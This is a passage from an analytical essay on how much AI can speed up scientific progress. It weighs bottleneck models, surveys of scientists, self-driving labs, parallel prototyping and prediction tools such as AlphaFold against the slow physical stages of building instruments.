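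If ten such projects started every year from now on, they would produce no discoveries for the first 3.7 years and about 63 within ten years. Projects already under way might add another ten. That total is within Amodei's range, but it depends on his assumption that most discoveries are independent. Three instruments that each depended on the previous one would take 11.1 years, however many other projects were running.

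### Two arguments for expecting less

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing more research need not mean more progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. Using AI to produce more research, they argue, is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Researchers can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, they pay more attention to work that is already famous and miss unusual ideas more easily.

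They acknowledge that progress is hard to measure, and AlphaFold does not count as disruptive by one of their citation-based measures. Their argument also applies less to instruments than to papers. They say better tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own, which is one reason they reject the idea that science is slowing mainly because the easy discoveries are gone. If so, using AI to build better tools should help more than using it to write papers. But they also report that mistakes in using machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and similar mistakes in an instrument's software would make it take longer to calibrate.

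Blekhman argues that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, then doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5%. Biologists still have to wait for mice to breed, for specialised instruments to arrive and for a turn at shared equipment. His 5% is only an example, though, and design took a far larger share of LIGO's development.

### What economists' models add

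Economists have built models in which slow stages hold back the rest. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as machines, materials and buildings. If AI became infinitely good at everything that third pays for, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that work, because telescopes, microscopes and PCR machines still had to do the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

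Amdahl's law limits the speedup from eliminating a third of the work to 1.5 times. Jones's limit is higher because he assumes that the money no longer needed for that third can go to the remaining work. That work then also gets done 1.5 times as fast, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For an instrument, the actual limit depends on whether money can speed up the slow step. Money can buy a second polishing line, but a large piece of glass will crack if it is cooled much faster.

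In Jones's model, however intelligent AI is, it also has to take over about half of the tasks people do before research can go ten times as fast. The result depends on how much one weak task holds back the others. Jones uses an estimate for the typical research field, but it came from differences between people in a team, and machines may behave differently.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead multiply four factors: how good scientists are at generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. Making design ten times as good therefore makes the whole process ten times as productive, even if testing doesn't improve. This is consistent with the 8.2 years above, which measures time rather than productivity. If AI raises the share of designs that work from 1% to 10%, a laboratory gets ten times as many successes from the same number of tests, but each test still takes as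 long as before.

### The Google and MIT survey

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) present some of the first broad evidence on how AI is affecting scientific work. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain.

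The scientists said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as what was holding them back, rising to closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

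Saving seven hours a week would shorten a whole project only modestly. A week's work that used to take 45 hours would now take 38, so a ten-year project would take about 8.4 years if every stage shrank in proportion. Checking the AI's work may reduce the saving further, since 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time on checking.

A survey like this can show where scientists feel held up, and they are in a good position to know that their ideas are piling up. Their estimates of hours saved are less reliable, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The respondents also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A backlog can grow even while a laboratory runs more experiments than ever, so a growing backlog doesn't prove that testing has slowed down. The survey also didn't measure whether the waiting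 hypotheses were any good.

Expectations are even weaker evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Yet in the usage records of 1,819 scientists, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. To find out whether AI is shortening the wait for instruments, someone would have to record when comparable projects with and without AI finish each stage.

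### Fewer rounds

If each round of testing is slow, the most direct way to save time is to run fewer rounds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which a machine runs an experiment, analyses the result and uses it to choose the next one. King helped build two early examples, Adam and Eve. Adam chose experiments that would best separate competing hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve applied the approach to drug discovery.

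Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed to find a fault. Suppose a fault in an instrument has 1,000 equally likely possible causes. Checking them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. If each test can rule out half of the remaining causes, ten are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But even a perfect experimenter couldn't reliably find the cause in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. Prior knowledge helps only if it makes some causes more likely than others.

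AI may be able to supply some of that knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a test of existing drugs against liver scarring (fibrosis). Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, picked two drugs, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In human liver cells, neither of Peltz's worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if all five drugs had been equally likely to work, the two that worked would both have been Co-Scientist's picks 30% of the time.

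Better choices also don't remove the need for a final test. Co-Scientist took two days to suggest how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, which a team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. The team knew the answer was correct because it had already done the experiments. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, writes that a set of plausible proposals can all rest on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could expose it.

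### Many prototypes at once

A team can also build several versions together instead of waiting for each one to fail. Suppose each prototype takes six months and has a one-in-five chance of working. Built one at a time, they take five rounds on average, or two and a half years. With five at once, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

so the team needs about 1.5 rounds, or nine months. It builds about 7.4 prototypes on average instead of five, so the cost is about half as much again.

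The calculation assumes that the prototypes fail for unrelated reasons. If all five share a fault that nobody has noticed, building five at once is no better than building one. Engineers also can't use one prototype's failure to improve the next if they build them all at once, and the first result still takes six months. For an observatory, only parts such as mirrors or sensors are cheap enough to build in several versions.

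### Doing without the instrument

A prediction can sometimes replace a measurement. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) says that finding one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while the AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. A biologist who needs only a rough structure of one protein may now be able to avoid a long wait. But it would be meaningless to multiply $100,000 by 200 million and claim a saving of $20 trillion, because nobody would have paid to measure most of those proteins.

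This depends on having plenty of earlier measurements to learn from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs so far tend to be in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology. Where nobody has measured anything similar, a prediction may be no better than a guess. As DeBardeleben writes, "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Amodei makes a similar point about particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that even superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

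### Faster organisations

Some delays come from how people organise the work. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Much of the speed came from having its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby. An instrument builder could similarly order parts with long delivery times early, book test facilities ahead and keep technicians available. This kind of preparation doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or an animal's response.

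Private money can shorten the wait for approval. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced that it would fund four observatories. One of them is Lazuli, a space telescope with a mirror about three metres wide, which the philanthropy hoped to launch as early as 2028. That would be much faster than Webb, but a planned launch date is weak evidence of speed, since Webb's launch slipped by years. In the observatory example, a donor who removed the whole five-year wait for approval would cut the total from 12.3 years to 7.3, but would still have to wait for the mirrors.

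Focused research organisations apply a similar idea to smaller tools. Each is a non-profit that employs a full-time team for a few years, often about five, to build one tool or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Its staff don't have to keep applying for grants or publishing papers, so they should lose less time between stages. But a fixed term doesn't speed up calibration, and it could slow adoption if the team breaks up before other laboratories have learned to use the tool.
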